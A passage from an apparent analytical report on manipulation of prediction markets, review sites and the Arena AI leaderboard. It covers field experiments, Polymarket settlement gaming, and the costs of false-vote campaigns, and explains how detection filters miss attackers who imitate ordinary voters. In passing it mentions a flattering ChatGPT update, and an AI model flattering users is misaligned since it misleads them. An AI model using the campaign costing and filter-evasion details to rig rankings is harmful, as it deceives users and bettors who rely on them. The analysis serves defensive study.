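All five differences are in the predicted direction, but only recent trading is significant at the 5% level. The researchers couldn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Metaculus users submit probabilities instead of trading, so nobody could have made a riskless profit from the difference between the two sites. If the Metaculus effect is real, it probably comes from giving traders a second opinion. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), prices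 reverted by only 37% in a week.

Rasooly and Rozzi also tested whether people correct prices faster for real money. In September 2024 Manifold announced markets in Sweepcash, a currency that users could redeem for dollars at about one to one. The researchers moved the price by 4 points, up or down at random, in 110 of these markets. The gap between the markets they moved up and those they moved down shrank from 8 points over the next six days but stayed above zero each day. Prices seemed to revert faster than in the first experiment, though the sample was small and these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, prices reverted by 43% in Sweepcash and 51% in Mana. The researchers couldn't follow the prices for longer because Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025.

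Neither experiment tested a market where traders could earn much by correcting a false trade. In the first experiment, the researchers skipped any market where their bet would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2. A trader who undoes a $2 bet when the price is near 50% earns about 10 cents on average. The Sweepcash bets cost $15.72 on average, and undoing one of those would have earned a trader about 60 cents.

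It's unclear how long the effect of a false trade would last in a market with millions of dollars at stake. The larger reward should attract more people who know the subject, but Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a shock of the same size would last longer there, because undoing it would take more money than cautious traders want to risk and because an expensive trade looks better informed. They also think their results understate what a determined manipulator could do, since they bet only once in each market and always the same amount.

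### Why earlier studies found quick correction

In an early field test from 1998, Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses at racetracks with pari-mutuel betting, where the odds depend on how much money is on each horse and the winners share the pool. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect of the bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled each bet after about 12 minutes, which by itself moved the odds back. The experiment shows that other bettors didn't follow the false money for long, but not how quickly they would have outweighed a bet that stayed in place.

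Hanson, Oprea and Porter studied manipulation in laboratory markets in 2006. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026), the other traders expected the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them, so prices stayed as accurate as before. That is good evidence about traders who suspect manipulation, but Manifold's users had no particular reason to suspect it, and a 5-point move looked like ordinary trading.

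Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Someone who buys regardless of the odds loses money, on average, to people who know the true odds. The more a manipulator is prepared to lose, the more others can earn by researching the question, and their trades bring the price closer to the truth. The argument assumes that informed traders have enough money and that the expected profit covers the cost of their research. On Manifold, where traders had about 10 cents to gain, the profit plainly didn't cover that cost.

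The historical evidence comes mainly from Rhode and Strumpf, who studied betting on American presidential elections in the early twentieth century. Politicians often bet on themselves to make their chances look better, and the recorded attempts moved prices only briefly. Other researchers have examined an attempt in a market on the 1999 Berlin state election and an apparent one during the 2012 US presidential campaign. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that in all such cases nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation. If the price falls a week later, other traders may have corrected it, or the candidate's chances may have worsened.

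Rhode and Strumpf also ran their own experiment during the 2000 presidential campaign, placing 15 bets in two related markets at the University of Iowa. That is too few to detect an effect like the one on Manifold. Judging by the standard errors in the Manifold study, a typical price there drifted by about 5 points in a week for unrelated reasons. A lasting 5-point push in a single market therefore looks much like normal movement, and it took hundreds of markets to tell the two apart.

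Some of the studies also measured different things. The laboratory studies tested whether prices remained accurate, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether prices stayed where the bets had pushed them. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If a correct price stays 3.75 points too high, as half of the one-week gap on Manifold implies, the expected score worsens by 0.0375², or about 0.0014. Few accuracy studies could detect such a small loss, but a 3.75-point rise might still satisfy a campaign manager who wanted a better headline.

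The older results conflict with the Manifold experiment less than they seem to. Horse races happen every day, and regular bettors probably agree roughly on the odds. In the model, that agreement makes a price hard to move. Laboratory traders knew that some of the others might be cheating. On Manifold, many of the questions were about one-off events such as elections, wars and new AI systems, and the average market had only 27 traders when the bet was placed.

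### Large trades and recent evidence

A large trade may be sincere even if it moves the price. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that about $30 million of bets on Donald Trump had moved the price in Polymarket's presidential election market. Many commentators suspected that the bets were meant to make Trump appear to be gaining momentum. Polymarket traced the accounts to a French trader and said he was acting on his own view of the election. Trump won, and the trader made tens of millions of dollars.

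His profit makes a sincere bet more plausible, but it doesn't show that the price was right before or after his trades. A candidate with a 50% chance wins half the time, so one election can't show whether the correct price was 50% or 60%. In October, other traders could see a large buyer but couldn't tell whether he knew something, and anyone who bet against him because they thought he was a manipulator lost money.

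Prediction markets have since grown. Dai and colleagues put the combined monthly trading on Polymarket and Kalshi, its main American rival, at about $24 billion in April 2026, up from less than $5 billion seven months earlier. Among the new studies of trading records they review, Diercks, Katz and Wright found that Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics forecast well. Three other teams found that a small group of sophisticated traders takes most of the profits, at the expense of ordinary users. One would expect these traders to correct false prices, but because they trade for profit, they have little reason to look at a small market with a small error. None of these studies repeated the Manifold experiment by moving prices at random in a large market.

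### When traders can change the result

All the evidence so far concerns events that the traders can't affect. A manipulator who buys a candidate's shares to push up the price still loses the money if the candidate loses. If traders can influence the result, a false price may become correct, and then nobody profits from betting against it.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyzes a two-person case of this. Alice and Bob each have some private information about a question, and each will later vote 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes. Alice trades first and changes the price from its starting value of 0.5. Bob may then trade, and afterwards both vote at the same time. Under one of the paper's payment rules, each trader earns the squared error of the price they found minus the squared error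 of the price they left.

Suppose Alice raises the price to 0.75. Whatever Bob does, she gains by voting 1, because a higher average suits her trade. If Bob trades, he has two good options:

- He can raise the price to 1 and vote 1. The average vote is then 1, and he earns (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625.
- He can lower the price to 0.5 and vote 0. The average vote is then 0.5, and he earns (0.75 − 0.5)², which is also 0.0625.

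A price of 0.75 is therefore the highest at which Bob is still willing to vote with Alice. At that price she earns 0.5² − 0.25², or 0.1875, three times as much as he does. If she raised the price to 0.8, he would earn 0.09 by voting 0 and only 0.04 by voting 1, so he would vote 0 and she would lose 0.09. She therefore stops at 0.75, and they both vote 1 and profit without communicating, regardless of what Bob knows about the question.

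The outcome changes if Bob is almost certain not to trade. The model then assumes that he votes honestly, so Alice does best to predict his vote and set the price accordingly. The price is then an honest forecast of the average vote, although Alice still votes to suit her trade. But if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's honest vote would be 1, a chance of about 5% that he will trade is enough to make the collusive price her better choice.

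Chakraborty and Das meant this as a worst case, since each person controls half of the result. They set aside large elections, where one voter has little effect. Their model shows that an accurate price doesn't prove the result is honest, because after Bob has traded, the final price always equals the average vote, even when both votes are false.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Dai and colleagues found evidence of large-scale manipulation of this kind. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket introduced a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. The result depended on an average of the latest prices on the main cryptocurrency exchanges, read at a single moment. A trader who held the contract could buy or sell real Bitcoin just before that moment to try to push the price above or below its starting level.

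In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 of these one-dollar contracts, far less than the $3.15 million of Bitcoin traded on Binance, the largest exchange. Yet after the contracts launched, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. When the contract was close to even, so that a small push could decide the result, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in other periods. In those close periods, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas traders who had real news would have moved the price for longer.

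The researchers classed about 1,600 periods as manipulated, the tenth with the most unusual late trading. In ordinary periods, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning shortly before the end lost 1% of the time. In periods classed as manipulated, it lost 34% of the time if the late trading went against it. Some of that difference comes from how the researchers selected the periods, because real news can also cause heavy late trading and overturn a likely result. The reversals are better evidence of manipulation, since news doesn't explain why the price bounces back.

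The late pushes could be innocent hedging, since a professional who has sold many of these contracts might buy Bitcoin to limit the possible loss. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation because a professional would build up the hedge over the whole five minutes, not in one burst at the end. Many of the late pushes also came when the contract was almost decided and needed hardly any hedging.

The researchers estimated that 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods over two months. Ordinary users lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. The researchers identified these accounts by their profits in those periods, so the list may include some people who were just lucky.

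The contract's design made a great difference. On a similar fifteen-minute contract, late trading rose by only 7%, and the researchers found no reversal in the price. The price has more time to move away from the line between winning and losing in a longer contract, so a late push less often decides the result. On 7 August, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on an average price. From 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only about a sixth as much.

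The signs of manipulation largely disappeared after the change. In the 79 days before it, 921 accounts picked out by the same method made $7.4 million in the manipulated periods. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000. This comparison exaggerates the effect a little, because any group chosen for its past winnings tends to do worse later. But the side favored by the late pushes also no longer won more often than in ordinary periods.

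Other traders on Binance began to reverse the false price within seconds, as the older literature would predict, but by then Polymarket had already used that price to settle the contracts and pay out. Hanson and Oprea's argument fails for a related reason. In their model the manipulator loses money to people who know the truth, but a trader who can change the result takes money from those people.

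### Contracts that pay on AI rankings

Several exchanges let people bet on which company or model will lead the AI rankings. Whether voters can influence these bets depends on which ranking the contract uses. Most of the contracts described below use Arena.

Under the rules in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, a yes share pays out if the chosen model ranks first on Arena at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a given date. The rules use the best rank that a model's confidence interval allows, so several models may share first place. The highest score breaks a tie, followed by the most votes and then the earliest release date.

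The confidence intervals make this contract look harder to manipulate than it is. The model with the highest score always shares first place, because no other model's interval can lie entirely above its own. The score then breaks the tie, so the contract pays on the highest score, even if the lead is only one point and well within the margin of error.

Kalshi's *TOPAI*, a contract on companies, has a stricter test. It pays only if the company's model holds first place alone, so the model's interval has to lie entirely above the runner-up's. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that this takes far more changed votes than swapping two scores. But Kalshi checks the ranking every day until the contract ends and pays if the company passes on any day.

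Similar contracts were on sale in 2026. Robinhood's *Best AI this week* offered a bet on which model would rank first on 10 August, with the same tie-breaks as Kalshi's contract on models. According to *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026), Polymarket's contract on the best AI model of 2026 will pay out based on Arena's text leaderboard at noon on 31 December. Polymarket also sells monthly versions. Both Robinhood and Polymarket use the ranking without style control, Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers, so a model gets full credit for votes it wins with long, heavily formatted answers.

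Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* contract pays on the average coding score at LiveBench, which tests models on programming tasks and scores the answers automatically, so false votes can't affect the result. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from August, confirms that the contract for the end of this year uses that score. It adds that LiveBench regularly rewrites its questions to stop models from simply memorising the answers. A developer can still influence the result by training a model for the test or choosing when to release it.

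| Contract | What decides it | When the exchange reads the result | Do human votes count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, best model | Highest score on Arena | Once, at 10 a.m. on a set date | Yes |
| Kalshi, best company | First place on Arena without a tie | Daily at 10 a.m. until a set date | Yes |
| Robinhood, best AI of the week | Highest score on Arena, without style control | On a set date | Yes |
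| Polymarket, best AI of the month or year | Arena's text leaderboard, without style control | Once, at noon on a set date | Yes |
| Kalshi, best coding model | Average coding score on LiveBench | Once, at 10 a.m. on a set date | No |

These contracts give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to cast false votes. According to Humphries, a Polymarket share that would pay out if Google had the best model in October cost 8 cents in late September. A trader who bought 25,000 shares at that price would pay $2,000 and receive $25,000 if Google won, though such a large order would push the price up and reduce the profit. Kalshi's rules for the company contract set 25,000 contracts as the "accountability level" for one member, which on American exchanges usually means that a larger holding may prompt questions. A position of that size could earn much more than the anonymous Reddit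 poster supposedly made by betting on Arena.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, roughly one thousand false votes changed a simulated ranking. Those votes might not cost much compared with false trades in a prediction market, but Arena's defences could stop them, and the gap between the leading models may be too large for them to close.

Other traders can't fix this kind of manipulation by trading. If false votes put a weaker model first, a yes share on that model pays $1, and a trader who bets on the better model loses. Someone on the losing side could report the suspicious votes to Arena before the contract ends, or cast false votes of their own.

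Kalshi's *Source Agency Trading Prohibitions* forbids such bets. It bars bets by employees of the organisation that publishes a result, people with inside information, and anyone who can influence the outcome. Read literally, the last rule excludes everyone who votes on Arena, since each vote changes the scores slightly. It would also be hard to enforce, because Kalshi knows who placed the bets but only Arena has records of how people voted.

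## Whether a rating pool corrects false votes

Traders correct a false price when they can see that it is wrong, can profit from fixing it, and are able to move it back. Even so, more than half of the distortion on Manifold remained after two months. Raters are in a worse position to correct errors than traders, because they seldom see them, usually earn nothing by fixing them, and often can't act against them.

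| | Who can see the error | What they gain by fixing it | How they can push back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Anyone with a better estimate | A profit, if they are right | Trade against the price |
| Arena | Hardly anyone outside the company | Nothing for visitors; perhaps a higher rank for a rival developer | Report it, or cast false votes of their own |
| Paid labelling | The employer, if it checks | Nothing for other raters; a better model for the employer | The employer can relabel comparisons or drop a rater |
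| Product feedback | Users who recognise a bad answer | Perhaps a better product later | Mark the answer down, or complain |

### Arena

Anyone can see from Arena's published scores that a model has risen, but it is harder to see that it rose unfairly. In a prediction market, the outcome eventually shows whose estimate was closer, but Arena has no such outcome to show whether a model deserved 1,500 points or 1,508.

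Other visitors can't check single votes either, because each battle has only one voter, the person who wrote the prompt. The video leaderboards used to be an exception, because people on the chat service Discord could vote on videos that someone else had requested. After moving the voting to its own site, Arena announced in March 2026 that only the prompt's author could now vote. This prevents a group from casting many votes on one pair of videos, but it also prevents other people from outvoting a false vote.

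Rival developers have the most to gain from exposing an inflated score. But an inflated model lowers the rank of every model it passes, so a developer that exposed the inflation would do all the work and share the benefit with its competitors. People who bet on the rankings have no reason to help, since their contracts pay out on the published score even if it is wrong.

Traders can also bet more when they are more confident. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, every trader whose estimate differs from the price bets at least a little, and traders can profit more when the price is further off. An honest visitor to Arena only compares two answers, and would vote the same way whether a model's score was right or 50 points too high. Someone trying to lower an inflated score would also have to cast false votes, by voting against that model whatever it wrote.

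### Paid labelling and product feedback

Paid raters usually can't see or change each other's labels. Their employer has a reason to fix false labels and can do so by paying for a second opinion or discarding a rater's work. But it hired raters because it had no answer key, so it can't tell from one comparison whether a label is false or reflects an unusual taste. It may notice the problem only when the finished model behaves oddly.

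Product feedback comes closest to a market, because the people who rate the answers also receive them. Suppose false ratings teach a chatbot a wrong claim about a medicine. Pharmacists who ask about it can mark the answer down, and training on their ratings would directly counter the error. This would be real reversion, but only if people who know the subject rate the answer. Users who don't know that the claim is wrong may accept it or even reward it, much as traders in Rasooly and Rozzi's model mistake a false price for information.

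Users can also expose an error without correcting it through their ratings, as they did when they complained about the flattering ChatGPT update.

### Dilution and reversion

The effect of a false vote can shrink even if nobody opposes it. The vote still counts, but it becomes a smaller share of the total as honest votes arrive. In the earlier example, a group added 500 false wins to a model with 11,000 wins and 9,000 losses, which raised its score by about 8 points. Another 20,000 honest votes, still 55% in the model's favor, bring it to 22,500 wins and 18,000 losses. Its lead over its opponents is then 400 × log₁₀(22,500 / 18,000), or 38.8 points, compared with 34.9 from honest votes alone, so the false votes now add only about 4 points.

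| Honest votes since the campaign | Gain that remains | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 points | 4.8 points |
| 20,000 | 3.9 points | 3.4 points |
| 60,000 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 180,000 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |

The gain halves each time the model's honest votes double, so if votes arrive at a steady rate, each halving takes twice as long as the one before. The margin of error shrinks more slowly, so after about 33,000 more honest votes, the remaining gain is smaller than the margin. Even then, 2 or 3 points can still decide the order of two close models.

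Opposing false votes would remove the gain much faster than honest votes. If another group added 409 false losses, the model would have 11,500 wins and 9,409 losses, the same ratio as 11,000 to 9,000. This would remove the whole gain, whereas 20,000 honest votes removed only half of it.

Dilution also requires the campaign to end. A group that adds 500 false wins for every 20,000 honest votes keeps the gain at nearly 8 points for as long as it continues. But if Arena still shows the best models more often, a model with an inflated score should collect honest votes faster, which speeds up dilution.

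In a fixed training set, the share of false labels doesn't shrink. If 250 of the 1,000 labels on a subject are false, a quarter are still false however many times the developer trains on the data. New labels reduce that share only if they cover the same subject. Old labels can also stay in use for years. In 2024, researchers were still training models on comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022.

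### A test with other people's votes

Min and colleagues measured how much other people's votes reduce a campaign's gain. They treated 90% of 1.7 million past votes as the existing record and drew between 20,000 and 100,000 votes from the remaining 10% to represent other visitors. The attackers knew which models were in each battle but couldn't see these visitors' votes.

The most effective method raised the target model ten places whether other visitors cast 20,000 votes or 100,000. The researchers tried five other methods, and the gain from each shrank by at most one place over that range.

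Dilution alone would produce much the same result. The existing record held about 1.5 million votes, so 100,000 more enlarged it by less than 7% and should have reduced a gain in points by a similar percentage. Halving the gain would have taken roughly another 1.5 million votes. The test also couldn't show what happens when people try to counter a campaign, because the other votes came from old records and the visitors who cast them weren't responding to one.

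### When voters can see earlier votes

On many other sites, people see earlier votes before they cast their own, so a false vote can influence later voters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this for five months on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive a false up-vote, a false down-vote or, for comparison, neither.

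A false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the effect appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news.

The false down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Some readers copied them and others corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out, as Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. The correction is a case of reversion without any financial reward. It may have depended on personal ties, because the site let users mark others as people they liked or disliked. Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian site about the press, carried a report that a commenter's friends tended to correct a false down-vote, while enemies didn't bother to correct a false up-vote.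 Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, told MIT News that the difference might reflect a generally positive mood on that one site.

Visible early success can also attract more success. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes field experiments that Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors ran on the funding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. The researchers gave some participants an early boost, such as money for a project or signatures on a petition, and tracked how much further support they attracted. According to a University College London announcement, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), the initial boost mattered, but twice as much funding didn't produce twice as much success. The boost helped most where people had started with very little.

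The evidence from petitions was weaker. In the 2014 experiments, planted signatures had no significant effect on 200 petitions. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, using 400 petitions and a wider range of planted signatures. The more signatures they planted, the more real ones followed, but the effect was small.

Where people can see the votes, the first few false ones may cause most of the distortion. On Arena, however, the 500th false vote moves a well-established score almost as much as the first.

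### How long bought reviews keep their effect

Amazon's product ratings show what can happen when customers see a false score and act on it. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers had recruited people through Facebook groups to write five-star reviews. Most sellers paid reviewers by refunding the price of the product. The average campaign lasted 23 days.

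After a campaign began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars. The average rating returned to its earlier level within two to four weeks, but sales and the product's position in search results were still higher after more than four weeks. After the campaign ended, sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products.

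The rise in one-star reviews looks like a correction. The false reviews probably persuaded people to buy products that disappointed them, and those buyers then left honest bad reviews. But this explains only part of the drop in ratings. The weekly average covers only that week's reviews, so it falls as soon as the false ones stop arriving, even if nobody complains. Amazon also deleted about half of these products' reviews, though it took more than 100 days on average. Because the sellers chose when to start and stop the false reviews, other changes in their business may also have affected the figures.

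### Which herding effects blind voting prevents

On the news site, a false up-vote made the next visitor more likely to up-vote too. A false win on Arena can't make the next visitor more likely to pick the same model, because visitors see neither the models' names nor other people's votes before they choose.

Blind voting also blocks the kinds of correction that the other sites had. A commenter's friends could see a false down-vote and counter it, but a fan of an AI model can't see the false votes against it. A disappointed Amazon customer can return to the product's page and leave one star, but someone who chooses a chatbot for its high rank and dislikes it can't request a battle that includes that model and have the vote count. So false votes on Arena mostly don't attract similar votes or provoke opposing ones, and the remaining correction is dilution by other votes.

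Some visitors can recognise a model by its style even though its name is hidden, and a high rank may make them think better of its answers. Rank could also influence the votes that Arena collects during ordinary chats, because those users may have chosen their model for its rank, though Arena corrects for their bias towards the company that made it.

Hiding the votes also can't stop people from following the published ranking. A company may choose the top model for its staff, and a journalist may report the new leader, even if false votes put it there. On Amazon, too, the products kept their better search positions after their ratings fell back.

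### The case for self-correction

One reason to think a false ranking won't last is that rivals and users watch the leaderboard closely. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 had reached second place, but users quickly noticed that the public version answered differently. This is good evidence that they can expose a misleading score, though in this case they had two versions to compare. A model with 500 false votes behaves the same way everywhere, so users would have no such difference to notice. Even with Llama 4, Arena still had to correct the ranking.

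New models also replace old ones quickly. Arena added 13 models to its text leaderboard in September 2026. Claude Fable 5 joined the leaderboard on 10 June, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, joined on 2 September. False votes for the older model matter much less once most readers have moved to the newer one. This turnover is the best-documented limit on how long a false rank matters, but it also gives a group regular chances to start again with a model that has few votes.

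A platform can also delete false votes afterwards, which removes their whole effect. In September 2025 Arena began to filter out users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its vote filters more consistently across all votes and reported only "minimal adjustments" to the rankings, with larger shifts possible on leaderboards with fewer votes. There may have been few false votes to find, or the filters may have missed them. Arena can also discard all votes from a given period, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its smaller leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

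Deleting false votes does little good unless it happens quickly. Amazon's average deletion delay of more than 100 days is longer than the 84 days between Claude Fable 5 and its successor on the text leaderboard. By then the developer has had its launch publicity, and traders have collected on any bets. A model already trained on the false votes also stays affected by them until the developer retrains it.

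Finally, opposed groups might cancel each other out. If one group adds 500 false wins to the example model and another adds 500 false losses, the model's lead is 33.2 points, 1.7 below its lead with honest votes alone. Together, the two groups have the same effect as 1,000 random clicks. But they cancel out only if they are similar in size and target the same model. If two groups each promote their own favorite, both models rise and may overtake a third that nobody is promoting.

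There is little evidence that groups balance in this way. On the news site, enemies did not counter false up-votes. Sellers on Amazon also have little reason to attack a rival, according to He and colleagues. By their formula, a seller whose $25 product costs $15 to make pays about $19 for a false review of it, including taxes and fees. A false review of a rival's $25 product would cost about $27, because the seller has to pay the full price. Any sales the rival lost might also go to many other sellers. On Arena, voting against a rival is no harder than voting for one's own model, so attacks are relatively easier there. The benefit of pushing down an inflated model is still spread across all the models below it. Nobody has shown that opposing campaigns on an AI leaderboard have cancelled out.

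## Limiting accounts and detecting coordinated voters

Other voters are unlikely to cancel out a campaign on Arena, so the site has to stop false votes itself. Logins, rate limits and bot checks make false votes harder to cast, and statistical tests are meant to detect those already cast.

### What a campaign costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues put a price on the first kind of defence in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. By their formula, a campaign of N actions costs

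⌈N / m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

An action is a battle or a vote. The site allows m actions per account, and each account costs c_account. The brackets round the number of accounts up to a whole number. Each action costs c_action, which might be the fee for getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The last term is the one-off cost of software that recognises the target model, which the researchers put at no more than $440. Without any defences, one account is enough and each action costs next to nothing, so the software makes up almost all of the cost.

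The table applies the formula to two campaigns from earlier in the report. The first moves an established model from second place to first and takes 45,000 battles. The second promotes a new model that appears in one in five battles and takes 5,000 battles. Each account costs 30 cents.

| Defences | Established model, 45,000 battles | New model, 5,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| None | $440 | $440 |
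| Login, no limit per account | $440.30 | $440.30 |
| Login, 100 battles per account | $575 | $455 |
| Login, 3 battles per account | $4,940 | $940 |
| Login, 100 battles per account, a fresh prompt each time | $99,135 | $11,015 |

Requiring voters to log in adds little to an attacker's costs unless the site also limits votes per account, because the attacker needs only one account. A limit would add nothing if new accounts were free, so the two defences only work together. Even then, they are cheap to overcome while accounts cost so little. According to The Jerusalem Post, research published in *Science* in December 2025 found that throwaway phone numbers, which can receive the text message that activates an account, typically cost less than 30 cents. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that now tracks such prices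 daily. A site that accepts an email address instead of a phone number may be even cheaper to fill with fake accounts.

A limit of three battles is close to what most people use. The 1.67 million votes in the simulations came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on ordinary use, such as the median. A median limit would still cut off up to half of the honest users, including the enthusiasts who supply the most votes.

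The last row assumes that the site rejects or discounts any prompt that someone has used before. The attacker then has to collect new answers and train new recognition software for every battle, at about $2.20 each, instead of paying $440 once for 200 reusable prompts. Both figures are based on 2024 prices, when the most expensive models tested cost $5 per million output tokens. They also assume that software trained on one prompt is useless for the next. But Min and colleagues found that software trained in advance picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it hadn't seen. Fresh prompts may therefore cost an attacker far less than $2.20 each.

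The formula also leaves out labour. At 30 seconds a battle, 45,000 battles would take one person 375 hours, so a campaign of that size almost has to use bots, and detecting them matters more than the price of accounts. The 5,000 battles for a new model would take one person 42 hours, or a dozen people an afternoon.

### Comparing one voter with the rest

Someone who votes to move a ranking should leave an unusual voting record. Huang, Nasr and colleagues test for this by asking how likely a user's votes would be if they came from an ordinary visitor. The site estimates from past votes the probability P that an ordinary visitor would cast each vote, and calculates

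T = −2 Σ ln P(xᵢ),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the user's votes. Unlikely votes make T larger. The site then simulates many ordinary visitors with the same number of votes, and flags the user if fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as high.

If ordinary visitors choose a model in 30% of its battles, a user who chooses it in eight of ten battles has a T of 20.7, compared with 12.2 for a user who chooses it in three. Only about one ordinary visitor in 630 would reach 20.7, so the site flags the first user.

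The test needs a reasonably long voting record. Someone who chose the same model in all three of their votes would escape detection, since 2.7% of ordinary visitors would do the same. A strict limit on votes per account therefore weakens the test by leaving too few votes to judge each account.

The test also flags honest people. With a 1% threshold, up to about 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the old records would fail by chance, and people with unusual tastes or specialised questions would fail more often. If only a few hundred accounts belonged to a campaign, most of the discarded votes would be sincere.

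As defined, the test catches only votes that are surprisingly unlikely. Someone who always votes for a popular model casts likely votes and gets a low T. It would help to look for voters whose choices always improve the same model's position, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest. Honest votes on a mixture of models should sometimes help that model and sometimes hurt it.

### Publishing altered scores

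In the simulations, the likelihood test caught attackers who supported their target and voted at random on other models. It failed against attackers who used the public ranking to imitate ordinary visitors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore considered publishing slightly altered scores. An imitator's votes would follow the altered scores, while honest visitors' votes would still follow the models' true strengths because they judge the answers in front of them. The site could then compare how probable a user's votes are under the true scores and under the altered ones.

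Small alterations to the published scores do little to expose imitators. Suppose one model is 20 points better than another, and the site swaps their published scores. Honest visitors choose the better model 53% of the time, and an imitator chooses it 47% of the time. The site would need roughly 700 votes on that pair for the evidence to favor imitation by 100 to 1. If the true gap were 100 points and the site reversed it, about 29 votes would be enough, but the public ranking would be badly wrong.

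Huang, Nasr and colleagues found the same trade-off when they added random noise to all the scores. More noise exposed more imitators but also misranked more models. The leading models' scores on Arena are so close that even modest noise would reorder them. The noise would also decide bets, since several contracts pay out based on the published score. Arena also releases its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results, which they couldn't do if the published scores included added noise.

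### How filters did in simulations

Min and colleagues tried three defences against their own simulated campaigns. The first targets the simplest strategy, in which a user votes only when the target model appears and so abstains many times in a row. The simulated site discarded a user's next 200 votes after a long run of identical choices. This removed about 80% of the places gained in the ranking, even when the rule required 100 identical choices in a row.

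An honest visitor who reads answers without voting could trigger the same rule, but losing votes would matter little to them because they rarely vote. Fleisig and colleagues recommend a similar restriction, because people who can skip battles freely can concentrate their votes on one model.

Min and colleagues' second defence, the likelihood test, worked against crude campaigns but missed many votes from attackers who behaved more like ordinary visitors. The third filtered votes instead of users, which avoids the problem of one person having many accounts. It discarded any vote in which the winner was a clear underdog based on past scores. The table shows how many places the target model still gained.

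| Strategy | Discard upsets against a 90% favorite | Against an 80% favorite | Against a 70% favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only on the target model | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Votes on every battle, using published scores | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Votes on every battle, using all past votes | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Even the strictest setting left the two strongest strategies with gains of six and seven places. It would also throw out every honest loss by the stronger model, while keeping every win, in any pair more than 147 points apart, the lead that makes a model a 70% favorite. Weak models would look weaker than they are, and an underrated model's wins over the leaders would not count. The filter would do nothing at the top of Arena's list, because no model in the top fifteen is close to being a 70% favorite against another.

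### Arena's current safeguards

Arena already had bot detection from the internet company Cloudflare, rate limits and checks for malicious users before Huang, Nasr and colleagues began working with the site. In their January 2025 paper, they reported that Arena planned to add login and Google's reCAPTCHA. Arena has since described several other measures, mostly in its changelog and help pages.

| Safeguard | What Arena has disclosed |
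|---|---|
| Repeated prompts | For the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, it keeps only a limited number of votes; this removed about 10% of all votes in July 2025 |
| Questions that try to reveal a model's name | An AI classifier finds these conversations and Arena drops them; they made up less than 4% of votes |
| Unusual voters | A filter since September 2025, with no published threshold or number of votes removed |
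| Rate limits | Limits for each model and for all chats together, with higher limits for people who log in; no figures |
| Accounts | One per person, through Google or an email address that isn't temporary |

Arena's filter for unusual voters may do less against organised campaigns than it seems to. Arena introduced it to remove users whose votes are arbitrary "rather than based on the quality of the responses", which describes careless clicking better than a campaign for one model. The same statistical method could catch both, but Arena hasn't explained what the filter measures. Secrecy makes sense because a published threshold would help attackers stay below it, but it also means nobody outside the company can judge how well the filter works.

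Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) forbids manipulating the leaderboard through "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes", paying or accepting payment for votes, and using the site through automated programs. It doesn't define "excessive", and the FAQ encourages people to vote as often as they like.

Arena still requires an account for only some modes. *How to Create an Account in Arena* (2026) lists these modes, including direct chat and the image and video sites, but not ordinary text battles. According to Arena's help page on rate limits (2026), the limits are partly meant to curb automated use, and nobody can pay to remove them.

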